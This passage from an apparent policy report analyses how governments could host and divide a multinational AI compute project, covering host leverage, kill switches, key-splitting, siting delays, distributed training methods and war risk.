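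In war games and crisis simulations, using a model a few months behind the latest matters less than the models' tendency to escalate, which the newest ones may share. Cyber drills are the strongest reason to ask a multinational project for its latest model, because the red team's skill determines whether the drill is useful. A ministry that plans no cyber drills can start with a downloaded model and one rack of servers, without waiting for a joint project to train a model.

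## Hosting as leverage over the other members

A government may also want to host part of a multinational compute project because hosting gives it leverage over the other members. If one of them broke the agreement, for example by keeping the finished model for itself, the host could switch off the project's chips on its soil. A member that had contributed only money would have much less to withhold, because the project would already have spent it.

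No government appears to have publicly asked for a site to gain leverage over the other members, and few would announce that they distrust their partners. The argument comes from researchers, who mostly have the United States in mind as the member that might break the agreement.

### Half the chips abroad and a switch for every founder

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the most detailed version, aims to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, because that could lead to a world dictatorship. But the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half on the territory of one or more of the other eight founders. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches that could stop the datacenters' chips from working.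 The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of at least six founders.

Placing half of the datacenters in the United States is partly meant to win Washington's support. Forethought's author also expects the United States to expand its electricity supply more easily than many other countries. The kill switches and split weights guard specifically against the United States taking full control of the datacenters after the project has created AGI.

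The other founders would have the formal power to shut down the American datacenters as well as their own. But a government that seizes a datacenter on its own soil can send in engineers to remove or bypass the shutdown switch. To do the same abroad, it would need the host's help or military force. The location of the chips therefore determines how much computing power the other members could still switch off after a seizure.

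MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, prefer Intelsat to CERN or the Manhattan Project as a precedent because AGI is likely to have mainly commercial uses. But Intelsat is little help in judging how much leverage a host would have over the other members, because its most valuable assets were satellites in orbit, which no member could host.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept switches that foreign leaders could use against it. It offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own, but nobody else's, if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement. Location would matter even more in this version. If Canada's chips were in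 Texas, Canada could destroy them only if the Americans on the site did not interfere.

Bostrom (2025) proposes a similar safeguard in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, but he would leave AGI to companies with shareholders around the world. He would spread their datacenters over several countries to make it harder for any government to expropriate them. If the United States broke its promises, the other hosts could seize the datacenters on their soil as a last resort. He also imagines a remote switch that works only when an agreed number of key-holders use it together.

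### How to split a key among nine governments

Forethought suggests splitting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. Because the weights file is very large, the project would probably split the short key that decrypts it instead.

Suppose three governments want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each government gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line, so any two governments can work out where it crosses the axis. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require six governments out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which even five points reveal nothing about the secret.

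If each founder had one part of the key, any six of the eight other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States. This fits badly with the plan's voting rules, which would let the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, block major decisions such as releasing a model's weights. Those decisions need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders.

The project could fix this by giving the United States four parts and each of the other eight founders one, and requiring nine of the twelve. The eight would then be one part short without the United States, which would need five of them to reach nine.

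### How large a share would deter a seizure

In a simple model of the scenario, the United States decides whether to seize the project, and the other hosts then decide whether to switch off the chips on their soil. Let *G* be what the United States gains from the seizure, *L* what it loses if the hosts switch off the chips, and *p* the probability that they do. The threat of a shutoff deters a seizure if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*.

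As an illustration, suppose the whole project is worth 100 points, each member benefits in proportion to its equity, and the project's value is proportional to its computing capacity. The United States gets 52 points if it keeps the agreement and 100 if it seizes everything and nobody responds, so *G* is 48. Hosts with 30 percent of the chips could destroy 30 points of value, and hosts that were certain to act would need more than 48 percent to deter a seizure. Forethought's plan gives them 50 percent, so a seizure would leave the United States with 50 points, 2 fewer than if it had cooperated.

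The margin is so thin that the result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Share abroad needed to deter | US points after a seizure, with half the chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts certain to switch off | More than 48% | 50 |
| 80% chance that hosts switch off | More than 60% | 60 |
| 80% chance, plus other penalties worth 20 points | More than 35% | 40 |
| Hosts certain to switch off, but the US replaces the lost chips after two years | No share is enough | 80 |

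A seizure pays whenever the last column is above 52.

The other penalties might include cutting off supplies of the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought lists this among the threats that could bring the United States into the project, and it chose some of the founders for their role in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of those machines, may therefore get more leverage from its factories than it would from a datacenter.

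The last row assumes that the 100 points arrive evenly over five years, and it excludes the cost of new chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American datacenter takes about as long as the two-year delay to go from approval to operation. If AI were advancing so fast that a few months decided who led, the United States could lose far more than 20 points by going two years without half the chips, and the threat might deter it after all.

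The hosts also have to act together. If the eight other founders shared their half equally, each would have 6.25 percent of the compute, but together they hold only 15 percent of the equity, less than 2 points each. The United States could offer two of them twice their normal return to leave their chips running. The other six would switch off 37.5 percent of the compute, leaving 62.5 percent running. After paying the two founders a total of 7.5 points, the United States would have 55, more than it gets by cooperating.

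Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic about small shares. They compare countries that host a meaningful share of AI infrastructure to the members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates production. They think even a single-digit share of global supply would probably be enough to cause real harm if the hosts could credibly take it offline. That may be true, but causing harm is easier than deterring a seizure. In the example, hosts with 9 percent of the project's compute could deter the United States from a breach worth 5 points, but not from one worth 48.

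An oil exporter that cuts production can also sell the oil later, and higher prices may make up for some of the lost sales. A datacenter can't save unused computing hours, and its chips lose value while they sit idle.

### Would the hosts go through with it?

Switching off a datacenter hurts the host too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, switching off a gigawatt would mean losing almost $2 billion a month. The owner would bear much of that loss, but the host would lose tax revenue and perhaps the computing its own hospitals and companies use.

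After a complete seizure, the hosts might have little left to lose by shutting everything down, because the United States could already have cut them out of the benefits. Their threat to do so is therefore more believable against a complete seizure than against a gradual one. Suppose the United States steered contracts and computing time to its own companies, and the other founders' return fell from 15 points to 12. They would lose the remaining 12 by shutting everything down, so they would more likely complain and carry on, and the United States could then take a little more.

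A reversible switch would help with small breaches, because the hosts could stop the chips for a day as a warning. Finnveden's version is worse suited to small disputes, since a government can destroy its chips only once. The simplest reversible switch is the breaker on the grid connection, but it does not work if the site generates its own power, as a growing number do. xAI's Colossus, for example, has about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The host of such a site would have to cut off the gas or send people inside.

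Seizing the chips, as Bostrom suggests, is more attractive to a host than destroying them because the host keeps the hardware. But it might not be able to run a seized datacenter, and the seizure could end its supply of new chips.

A more serious objection is that the United States could copy the weights before anyone used the switch. Encryption protects only the stored file. Once six founders had approved a model for use, the chips at every site that ran it, including the American ones, would hold a working copy in memory. Secure hardware would probably only delay a government that controlled the building.

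With a copy of the weights, the United States would lose computing capacity in a switch-off but keep the model. If the model and half the chips were worth 70 points to it, it would still gain from a seizure even if every host responded. The other hosts might also have copied the weights from their own sites, which would deny the United States the monopoly it wanted. But several governments would then have unrestricted copies of a very powerful model, which the project was meant to prevent.

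### Too many vetoes

Any four founders could block decryption by withholding their parts of the key, even four of the smaller ones, which would together hold about 7.5 percent of the equity. The plan's author may want this for a dangerous new model, since the project is meant to gain time to go slowly at critical moments. The veto would be less welcome if the project had to replace a faulty model quickly, or if four governments used it to get a better deal on something else.

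The kill switches could instead be too easy to use. Forethought's plan doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If any of the nine leaders could, and each had a 2 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake or for domestic political reasons, the chance of an unjustified shutdown in any given year would be about 17 percent.

Bostrom's switch would reduce that risk by requiring several key-holders, but how much depends on the number required. If three governments could stop the chips, the United States would have to win over or intimidate six of the other eight to prevent a shutdown. If it took six, the United States would need to hold back only three. A higher threshold therefore makes the project easier to seize, though it also protects it from a rash prime minister.

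### Raymond Vernon's obsolescing bargain

A host can also use its position against partners that have kept all their promises. The economist Raymond Vernon described the mechanism in a 1971 book about multinational companies. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so governments offer it good terms. Once it has built a mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand new conditions or take the mine over, and the original bargain becomes obsolete. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

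A joint project could face the same problem. A country with cheap hydropower might promise low taxes and quick permits to attract the datacenter. After the project had spent $10 billion there, a new government could ask for a higher tax, more computing time or a larger say in how the members use the model. The members might agree, because building elsewhere would take years.

Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to clients, applies this reasoning to AI datacenters and concludes that the host has more practical leverage once the investor has spent the money. The firm recommends protection through investment treaties, of which at least 2,608 are in force. It has an obvious interest in worrying investors, but it makes only modest claims for this remedy. Arbitrators usually award compensation rather than order a government to restore a permit, and an award that takes several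 years is little help to a project that needs its chips back within a month.

The historical evidence for Vernon's theory is strongest in mining and oil. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Anaconda got no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation. In manufacturing, hosts gained much less. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American companies in 49 countries and found no general shift of power to the hosts over time. Kobrin concluded that where technology keeps changing, the bargain becomes obsolete very slowly and the company may even get stronger. Vernon also recognised that companies regained their advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding.

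AI datacenters have features of both kinds of industry. The land, building and power connection are as immovable as a mine, but about three-quarters of the money is spent on equipment that the owner could in principle remove. Eden and colleagues recount a similar case in Canada, where oil companies defeated a national energy programme partly by moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment.

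### Chips that move and age

Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while others, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, are much harder to steal. But if the host wanted to keep the chips, their owner would have to get even the portable ones past a gate, an airport and a customs office that the host controls. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that used chips are no good to a buyer without power, cooling, networking and people who can run them. An owner moving its chips home would need the same things, and it would probably have already filled any spare powered building it had there. Control of the powered building therefore gives the host more leverage than the building's share of the cost suggests.

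The host loses more leverage because the equipment ages than because it can be moved. If a $1 billion site has $750 million of equipment that lasts five years, the equipment loses $150 million of value a year. The assets the host holds therefore fall from $1 billion on opening day to about $400 million four years later. The host's leverage is greatest just after new chips are delivered and declines until they are nearly worn out, when the project is deciding where to send the next batch.

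How fast this happens depends on how long chips stay useful. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that their economic life was only two to three years. Amazon's cloud business puts it at five to six (Fortune, 2026). Burry's figure now looks too low for chips in general. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract that runs until 2029 for A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020 (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*). Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this partly to the shortage of power. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that Google and Microsoft retired several older models seven to nine years after launch, although none had stopped working. It adds that a chip earns most of its money early in its life.

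Chips on its soil could therefore give a host leverage for five years or more, as long as the project needs capacity for inference. Old chips give it much less power over the training of the newest model. If the project doubled its compute every year and put all the new chips in the United States, the hosts' share would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent after one year and 12.5 percent after two. Under the game's assumptions, the hosts could no longer deter a seizure after the first year.

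Forethought's draft treaty would prevent this, because it applies the 50 percent rule to all of the project's compute, not only the first datacenters. The members would have to measure compute by performance. If they counted chips or megawatts, the United States could keep the newest chips at home, send older ones abroad and still meet the target.

### Sites that the host does not run

The comparison with OPEC has another weakness, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. Most OPEC governments control their oil through state companies, while foreign companies own many datacenters. If Microsoft builds a datacenter in Kenya, Kenya does not automatically control the models trained there. It could cut the power but not use the computing for its own purposes.

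A foreign-run site may even leave the host with less control over its own territory. Critics of Pine Gap, the joint Australian-American intelligence base, have long argued that Australia gave up some of its sovereignty over the site and that the base could draw the country into American wars. Australian governments reply that the base operates with their full knowledge and concurrence. Pine Gap is in the desert, where few voters see it. An American-run datacenter on the edge of Sydney or Melbourne would be much more conspicuous, and a government could struggle to justify it if the public did not trust Washington.

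The comparison also partly supports hosting. Australians work inside Pine Gap, and a host with its own staff in a joint datacenter would be more likely to notice a breach, such as an unauthorised training run or a transfer of the weights. Early warning matters because shutting the datacenter down is most useful before the weights have been fully copied. A host that wants leverage therefore needs its own engineers on site, a right to inspect the machines and control of the power supply.

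The United States has reason to refuse these terms. Brookings warns that foreign hosts of American AI infrastructure could gain leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and that the cost of relocating would make this hard to undo. It draws an imperfect analogy with Taiwan, where the concentration of chipmaking has left the United States dependent on a place it might have to defend. Forethought's safeguard is the same dependence that Brookings wants American officials to avoid. In negotiations, the United States might accept foreign sites but insist that American companies run them. The other members would then host half of the datacenters but gain very little leverage.

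## What spreading the project costs, with a worked siting plan

When the members of a multinational compute project put part of it outside the United States, they mainly lose time. Chips cost about the same everywhere, but a typical German datacenter takes 18 months longer to start up than one in a favourable American state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of such delays with a financial model for their Carnegie study, and their figures are detailed enough to compare several ways of dividing a project among countries. Distance may also make it less efficient to train one model on chips in several countries at once. In return, the members get access to more power grids and some protection against a war or a political ban.

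### One datacenter in ten countries

The Carnegie model places the same hypothetical 100-megawatt AI datacenter in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It estimates the datacenter's life-cycle value in each country, which is the present value of the returns an owner can expect over its working life. The largest site in early 2026 was about ten times as big, but most costs grow in proportion to capacity, so the results should roughly apply to a site that size.

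The owner in the model fills the datacenter with Nvidia's GB200 chips and reaches full capacity a year after opening. The price starts at $10 per chip-hour and falls as newer chips arrive. Customers use the chips 70 percent of the time. The owner replaces them every four years, and after twelve years the site is worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The model discounts future income by about 6 percent a year on top of inflation. On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion.

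Revenue is the weakest part of the estimate. The model assumes that a site earns the same in every country, but a 5 percent rise in revenue would add 8.5 percent to the site's value, more than twice the 3.5 percent advantage that the top-ranked country, the UAE, has over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the data secret, and they trust the trends more than any single figure.

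### Months to first operation

The UAE has the shortest time to power, at around 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. The United Kingdom takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42, and most of the other countries take between two and three years. Each figure is the average of two cases, one where the owner runs the site on gas turbines until the grid connection arrives and one where it waits for the grid.

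The American estimates have the best evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 20 large projects from Epoch AI's database and found an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these to 18 and 30 because the database may over-represent unusually fast projects and the queues for grid connections are getting longer. For grid-powered sites in India, they relied mainly on two projects by one company, Colt, and estimated 39 months. They have moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for every country except the United States.

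The UAE figure depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE, which finished its first two buildings after 19 months, roughly in line with that figure. Individual sites can differ widely from the national figure. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had power for its first 147 megawatts after 13 months, while a 720-megawatt datacenter planned in Northumberland, in north-east England, is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

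The timeline also starts only once a project has its main permits and a plan for getting power. *AI data centres in Europe*, a submission to the European Commission from CFG, the think tank behind the CERN for AI blueprint, estimates that permitting takes more than 24 months in most EU countries and often more than 48. It proposes special zones where authorities would have 180 days to decide and a missed deadline would count as approval. CFG is campaigning for faster permits, so it has a reason to stress the slow cases. American projects need permits too. Still, a German site that starts as an empty field is probably more than 18 months behind a Texan one.

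### Delay, power prices and tax

Phillips-Robins and colleagues changed one assumption at a time for the American site and recorded how much value it lost:

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, mostly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
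| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | $61 million |

They conclude that governments worry too much about electricity prices and tax breaks and too little about speed. An American owner should be willing to pay twice as much for electricity if that lets the datacenter open a year sooner.

The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million. The increases are uneven because the model discounts money in whole years, so a short extra delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year and make it look cheaper.

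A simple calculation gives similar results. At a 6 percent discount rate, an owner who receives $10 billion of value a year late loses $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06), or $566 million. An 18-month delay raises the loss to $837 million. The model therefore treats a delay mainly as income that arrives later. It leaves out what Phillips-Robins and colleagues call compounding effects, such as a developer falling behind its rivals because it has less computing power for research.

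Their ranking of time above electricity holds for the changes in the table, but it may not hold for the actual gaps between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. In the model, a 50 percent price increase leads to a loss of $221 million, and a 100 percent increase to a loss of $441 million. If the loss kept rising in proportion, British prices would cost an American-style site about $880 million. The ten extra months a British site takes would cost about $480 million, so electricity looks like the more expensive problem for Britain.

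British AI growth zones offer an electricity discount, but it is too small to close the price gap with the United States. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 megawatts all year costs $66 million, and tripling the price adds $131 million. The discount is worth up to £80 million a year for a 500-megawatt site, or £16 million per 100 megawatts, which is about a sixth of the added cost.

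### Splitting one training run

Whether chips in several countries can train one model depends on how much data the sites must exchange and how often. In the usual method, data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step the sites divide up a batch of text, and each calculates how its share would change the weights. They average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the same average everywhere so that the copies stay identical. At every step, each site must therefore exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights.

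Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* tests the idea on an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites across the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each step would take about 4.8 seconds of computing. At 16 bits per number, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits. A link that carries 6 petabits a second would send them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.02 seconds to travel through the fibre. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters.

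Putting an ocean between the sites makes this much harder. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a total capacity of 200 terabits a second, a thirtieth of the capacity of each link in Epoch AI's design. The gradients in that design would take 5.8 seconds to cross the cable, longer than the training step itself. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the exchange would take 0.22 seconds with the whole cable and 2.2 seconds with a tenth of its capacity.

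Distance itself is a smaller problem. Signals take about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a 25,000-kilometre ring through the United States, Britain, Germany and South Korea would add about an eighth of a second to each step.

Companies already train models across several buildings, mostly close together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster too large for one building. Its designers keep each copy of the model inside a single building or network zone, because the chips that share a copy are the most sensitive to delay. Only the exchange between copies crosses between buildings. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and that in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart.

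Long links can slow training even when their nominal capacity is sufficient. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) examines collisions between traffic from a distant datacenter and local traffic. Congestion signals reach the sender several milliseconds too late, and the network drops data. The paper's system holds the dropped data near its destination until the congestion clears, which shortened training steps by up to 14 percent. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation from the fibre manufacturer Corning, found that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce how much use a developer gets from its chips. This is less optimistic than Epoch AI's estimate, though a few milliseconds should matter less in a run with five-second steps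 than in one with short steps.

### Methods that synchronise less often

The sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then sends only the net change in its weights. A central program combines the changes, updates a master copy and sends it back. Exchanging data after every 100 steps instead of after every one cuts total traffic a hundredfold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round.

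Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a method that removes the wait. The central program combines whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later with a fresh copy of the model.

Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than data parallelism. In the team's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight datacenters, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits a second with each number compressed to 4 bits. If both requirements grew in proportion to model size, a model as large as K3 would need about 111 terabits a second with data parallelism, more than half of MAREA's capacity, and about 470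 gigabits a second with Decoupled DiLoCo, less than 0.25 percent of it.

Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four American regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run used links of only 2–5 gigabits a second and was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. The distant groups were about as fast as the same method run inside one datacenter, which is a fairer comparison.

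The larger uncertainty is whether the resulting model is as good. In Google's tests of 9-billion-parameter models, the one trained by eight separate groups scored 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for the conventionally trained model, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. These differences are small, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier DiLoCo results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting computing power by a third. On an 800-megawatt project, that would be like losing 267 megawatts.

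The newer results suggest that better methods have removed most of that penalty, at least for small models. Google's team also found that its method compares better with conventional training as models grow. But nobody has published a test on a model anywhere near the frontier, and a project that relied on split training would risk far more than it could lose through late construction.

Other groups have trained larger models over slower connections. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes DiLoCoX, a variant used to train a 107-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabit a second with little reported loss of quality. *Covenant-72B* (2026) presents a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave freely. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. But according to Epoch AI, the largest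 finished runs of this kind at the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models.

The test most like a multinational project was less successful. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model on three supercomputers with different hardware, networks and queues. Communication took only 6 percent of the time, but the model predicted text worse than one trained in a single place, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 (lower is better). The paper concludes that training across sites is useful for combining scattered computing time but does not yet compete with a single cluster.

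### Giving the foreign sites other work

A project can avoid much of this problem by giving its sites different jobs. Developers now do a growing share of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. The attempts are independent of one another, so distant machines can generate them using slightly outdated weights. When the company Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

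The foreign machines still need regular copies of the new weights. *TensorHub* (2026) measured how long chips wait for these copies when one datacenter does the training and another generates the attempts. Each chip normally waited 7.8 seconds per update. When one pair of chips fetched the weights and the others copied from that pair, the first two waited 2.5 seconds and the rest waited 0.45 seconds. Chips in Britain or South Korea could therefore generate attempts for a training cluster in Texas, and later run the finished model for users nearby.

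Both this arrangement and data parallelism put a full copy of the weights at every site, which gives thieves more targets and each host a copy to seize. A project could instead put different layers of the model in different countries, so that no site had all of it. Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet by splitting it this way and compressing the data that pass between the layers by up to a hundredfold. But that model is tiny by current standards, and the layers would have to communicate constantly.

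### More grids and fewer angry neighbours

Spreading a project out makes it easier to find power. Epoch AI looked for American gas plants with unused capacity and found that the best location, in Maryland, could spare about 800 megawatts. The plant runs mostly during peak demand and produces 2 percent of what it could. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to an American grid take over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build lines for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt.

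Smaller sites could use existing grid capacity. According to a study that Epoch AI cites, American grids could take another 76 gigawatts of datacenters if the owners cut their consumption for the equivalent of 22 hours a year.

However, all of that capacity is in one country, so a project could put its blocks in Texas, Indiana and Maryland and get most of the same benefit without crossing a border. Epoch AI also expects companies to keep building single campuses of up to about a gigawatt because they are simpler to run, and to prefer a spread-out cluster only above 10 gigawatts. The search for power is therefore a weak reason to take an 800-megawatt project abroad.

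Public opposition is a somewhat better reason to spread the project. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new datacenters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that voters would accept the industry more readily if several countries shared the burden. They offer no evidence for this, and Essex residents bothered by the noise of a nearby datacenter are unlikely to mind it less because Texas has datacenters too.

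The risk of a national ban is a stronger argument for spreading the project across countries. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a datacenter moratorium that would stop every unfinished American block at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect. Guarding against it would require sites in another country, since moving from Virginia to Texas would not help.

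### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck two Amazon cloud datacenters in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported the American military. A country that hosts a secure instance for an ally could attract the same kind of attack.

By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, and insurers lowered the maximum they would cover. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war. The chief executive of Constellation Energy, an American power company, asked who would insure a $20 billion site that could be "taken out by a $5,000 drone".

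The Carnegie model includes two war scenarios for the UAE. A short war delays construction by six months, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. The UAE then goes from 3.5 percent ahead of the United States to 1.7 percent behind. A long war delays construction by a year, raises the same costs by 20 percent, and adds a 1 percent premium. The UAE then falls 7.8 percent behind and ranks sixth.

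These premiums may be too low. An owner that insured a whole site at the quoted wartime price would pay 5 percent of its value, which is five to ten times what the scenarios assume. But prices in the first weeks of a war are probably unusually high, and an owner could insure only part of the site.

The UAE's reported decision to split up the Stargate campus suggests that the war has already changed where datacenters are built. Splitting it makes sense if each site is a less attractive target and the others can keep running if one is hit.

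Spreading a project across countries makes a total loss less likely but a partial loss more likely. Suppose each of four countries has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its datacenters. A project in one of them has a 2 percent chance per year of losing everything. If the project is spread equally over all four, and the risks are independent, it has about an 8 percent chance of losing at least a quarter and almost no chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but it goes up if the project adds a country more dangerous than the rest, as Gulf countries now are.

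The protection also depends on the training method. With ordinary data parallelism, a missile that hits one site stops the run everywhere until engineers reorganise it. Decoupled DiLoCo was designed to tolerate machine failures. In Google's simulation of frequent breakdowns among 1.2 million chips, it kept 88 percent of computing time useful, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop broken machines.

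### Eight blocks in four countries

Suppose the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Germany plan an 800-megawatt project in eight blocks of 100 megawatts. If every block opened on the American schedule, each would be worth about $10 billion, for a total of about $80 billion. A British block opens 10 months later than an American one, a South Korean block 16 months later and a German block 18 months later.

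Carnegie's loss figures are for an American site, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the results are similar elsewhere. Drawing straight lines between the figures for 6, 12 and 18 months gives the loss for each foreign block:

- United Kingdom, 10 months: 353 + 4/6 × (543 − 353) = $480 million
- South Korea, 16 months: 543 + 4/6 × (877 − 543) = $766 million
- Germany, 18 months: $877 million

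The members could divide the blocks in several ways:

| Plan | US | UK | South Korea | Germany | Loss | Share of $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | 800 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure instances abroad | 785 MW | 5 MW | 5 MW | 5 MW | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Half in the United States | 400 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | $2.6 billion | 3.3% |
| Equal shares | 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW | $4.2 billion | 5.3% |

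The half-and-half plan has the same American share as Forethought's proposal. Its loss is the South Korean and German figures plus twice the British one, or $2,603 million. Equal shares double all three figures, which gives $4,246 million. A 5-megawatt instance is a twentieth of a block, so the loss for three of them is a twentieth of $2,123 million, or $106 million. That is probably too high, because an instance this small may fit into a building that already has power.

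The uneven steps in Carnegie's figures hardly affect the totals. At a constant rate of $49 million per month of delay (the 18-month loss divided by 18), the half-and-half plan loses $2.6 billion and the equal-shares plan loses $4.3 billion.

A finance ministry can learn the most from the German block. Epoch AI estimates that building a datacenter, excluding chips, costs about $12 million per megawatt, or $1.2 billion for a block. Moving that construction work to Germany would cost the project $877 million, and some of the work would go to foreign suppliers anyway. The project could instead pay Germany several hundred million dollars, in cash or computing time, to go without a block, and both sides might be better off. Moving a secure instance to Germany would cost the project about $44 million.

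The half-and-half plan loses $2.6 billion. It would break even if building everything in the United States made the last four American blocks open about 14 months late, because each of those blocks would then lose $650 million. The foreign blocks open 13.5 months late on average, so comparing the plans amounts to comparing the two delays.

A 14-month delay is possible if all eight blocks share one campus and have to wait for a single 800-megawatt grid connection. It is less likely if they are in several states or start on gas turbines. An Amazon datacenter in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. The all-American plan is probably still faster unless the members expect a national ban or a serious shortage of turbines.

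### What could change the totals

Power prices would make the foreign blocks more expensive. If British electricity cost $880 million per block, as estimated above, two British blocks would raise the half-and-half plan's loss to about $4.4 billion. This figure excludes differences in tax and construction costs, and German and South Korean power prices.

Higher revenue could have the opposite effect. In January 2026, Amazon and Google charged 23 percent more for older Nvidia chips in South Korea, while prices in most of the other countries were within 10 percent of one another. Under the model's rule, a South Korean block would need less than 5 percent more revenue to make up for opening 16 months late. The high prices may disappear as companies build more datacenters there. They also don't matter for computing the project uses for its own training.

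The discount rate may matter even more. If the members used a 3 percent rate, as a government with cheap borrowing might, and each block were still worth $10 billion, the half-and-half plan would lose about $1.3 billion. If they used a 20 percent rate, because AI was advancing so fast that late computing power would be worth much less, the loss would be $7.4 billion. A coalition that wants to stay at the frontier should probably use a rate closer to 20 percent, while a health ministry planning hospital services could reasonably use 3 percent.

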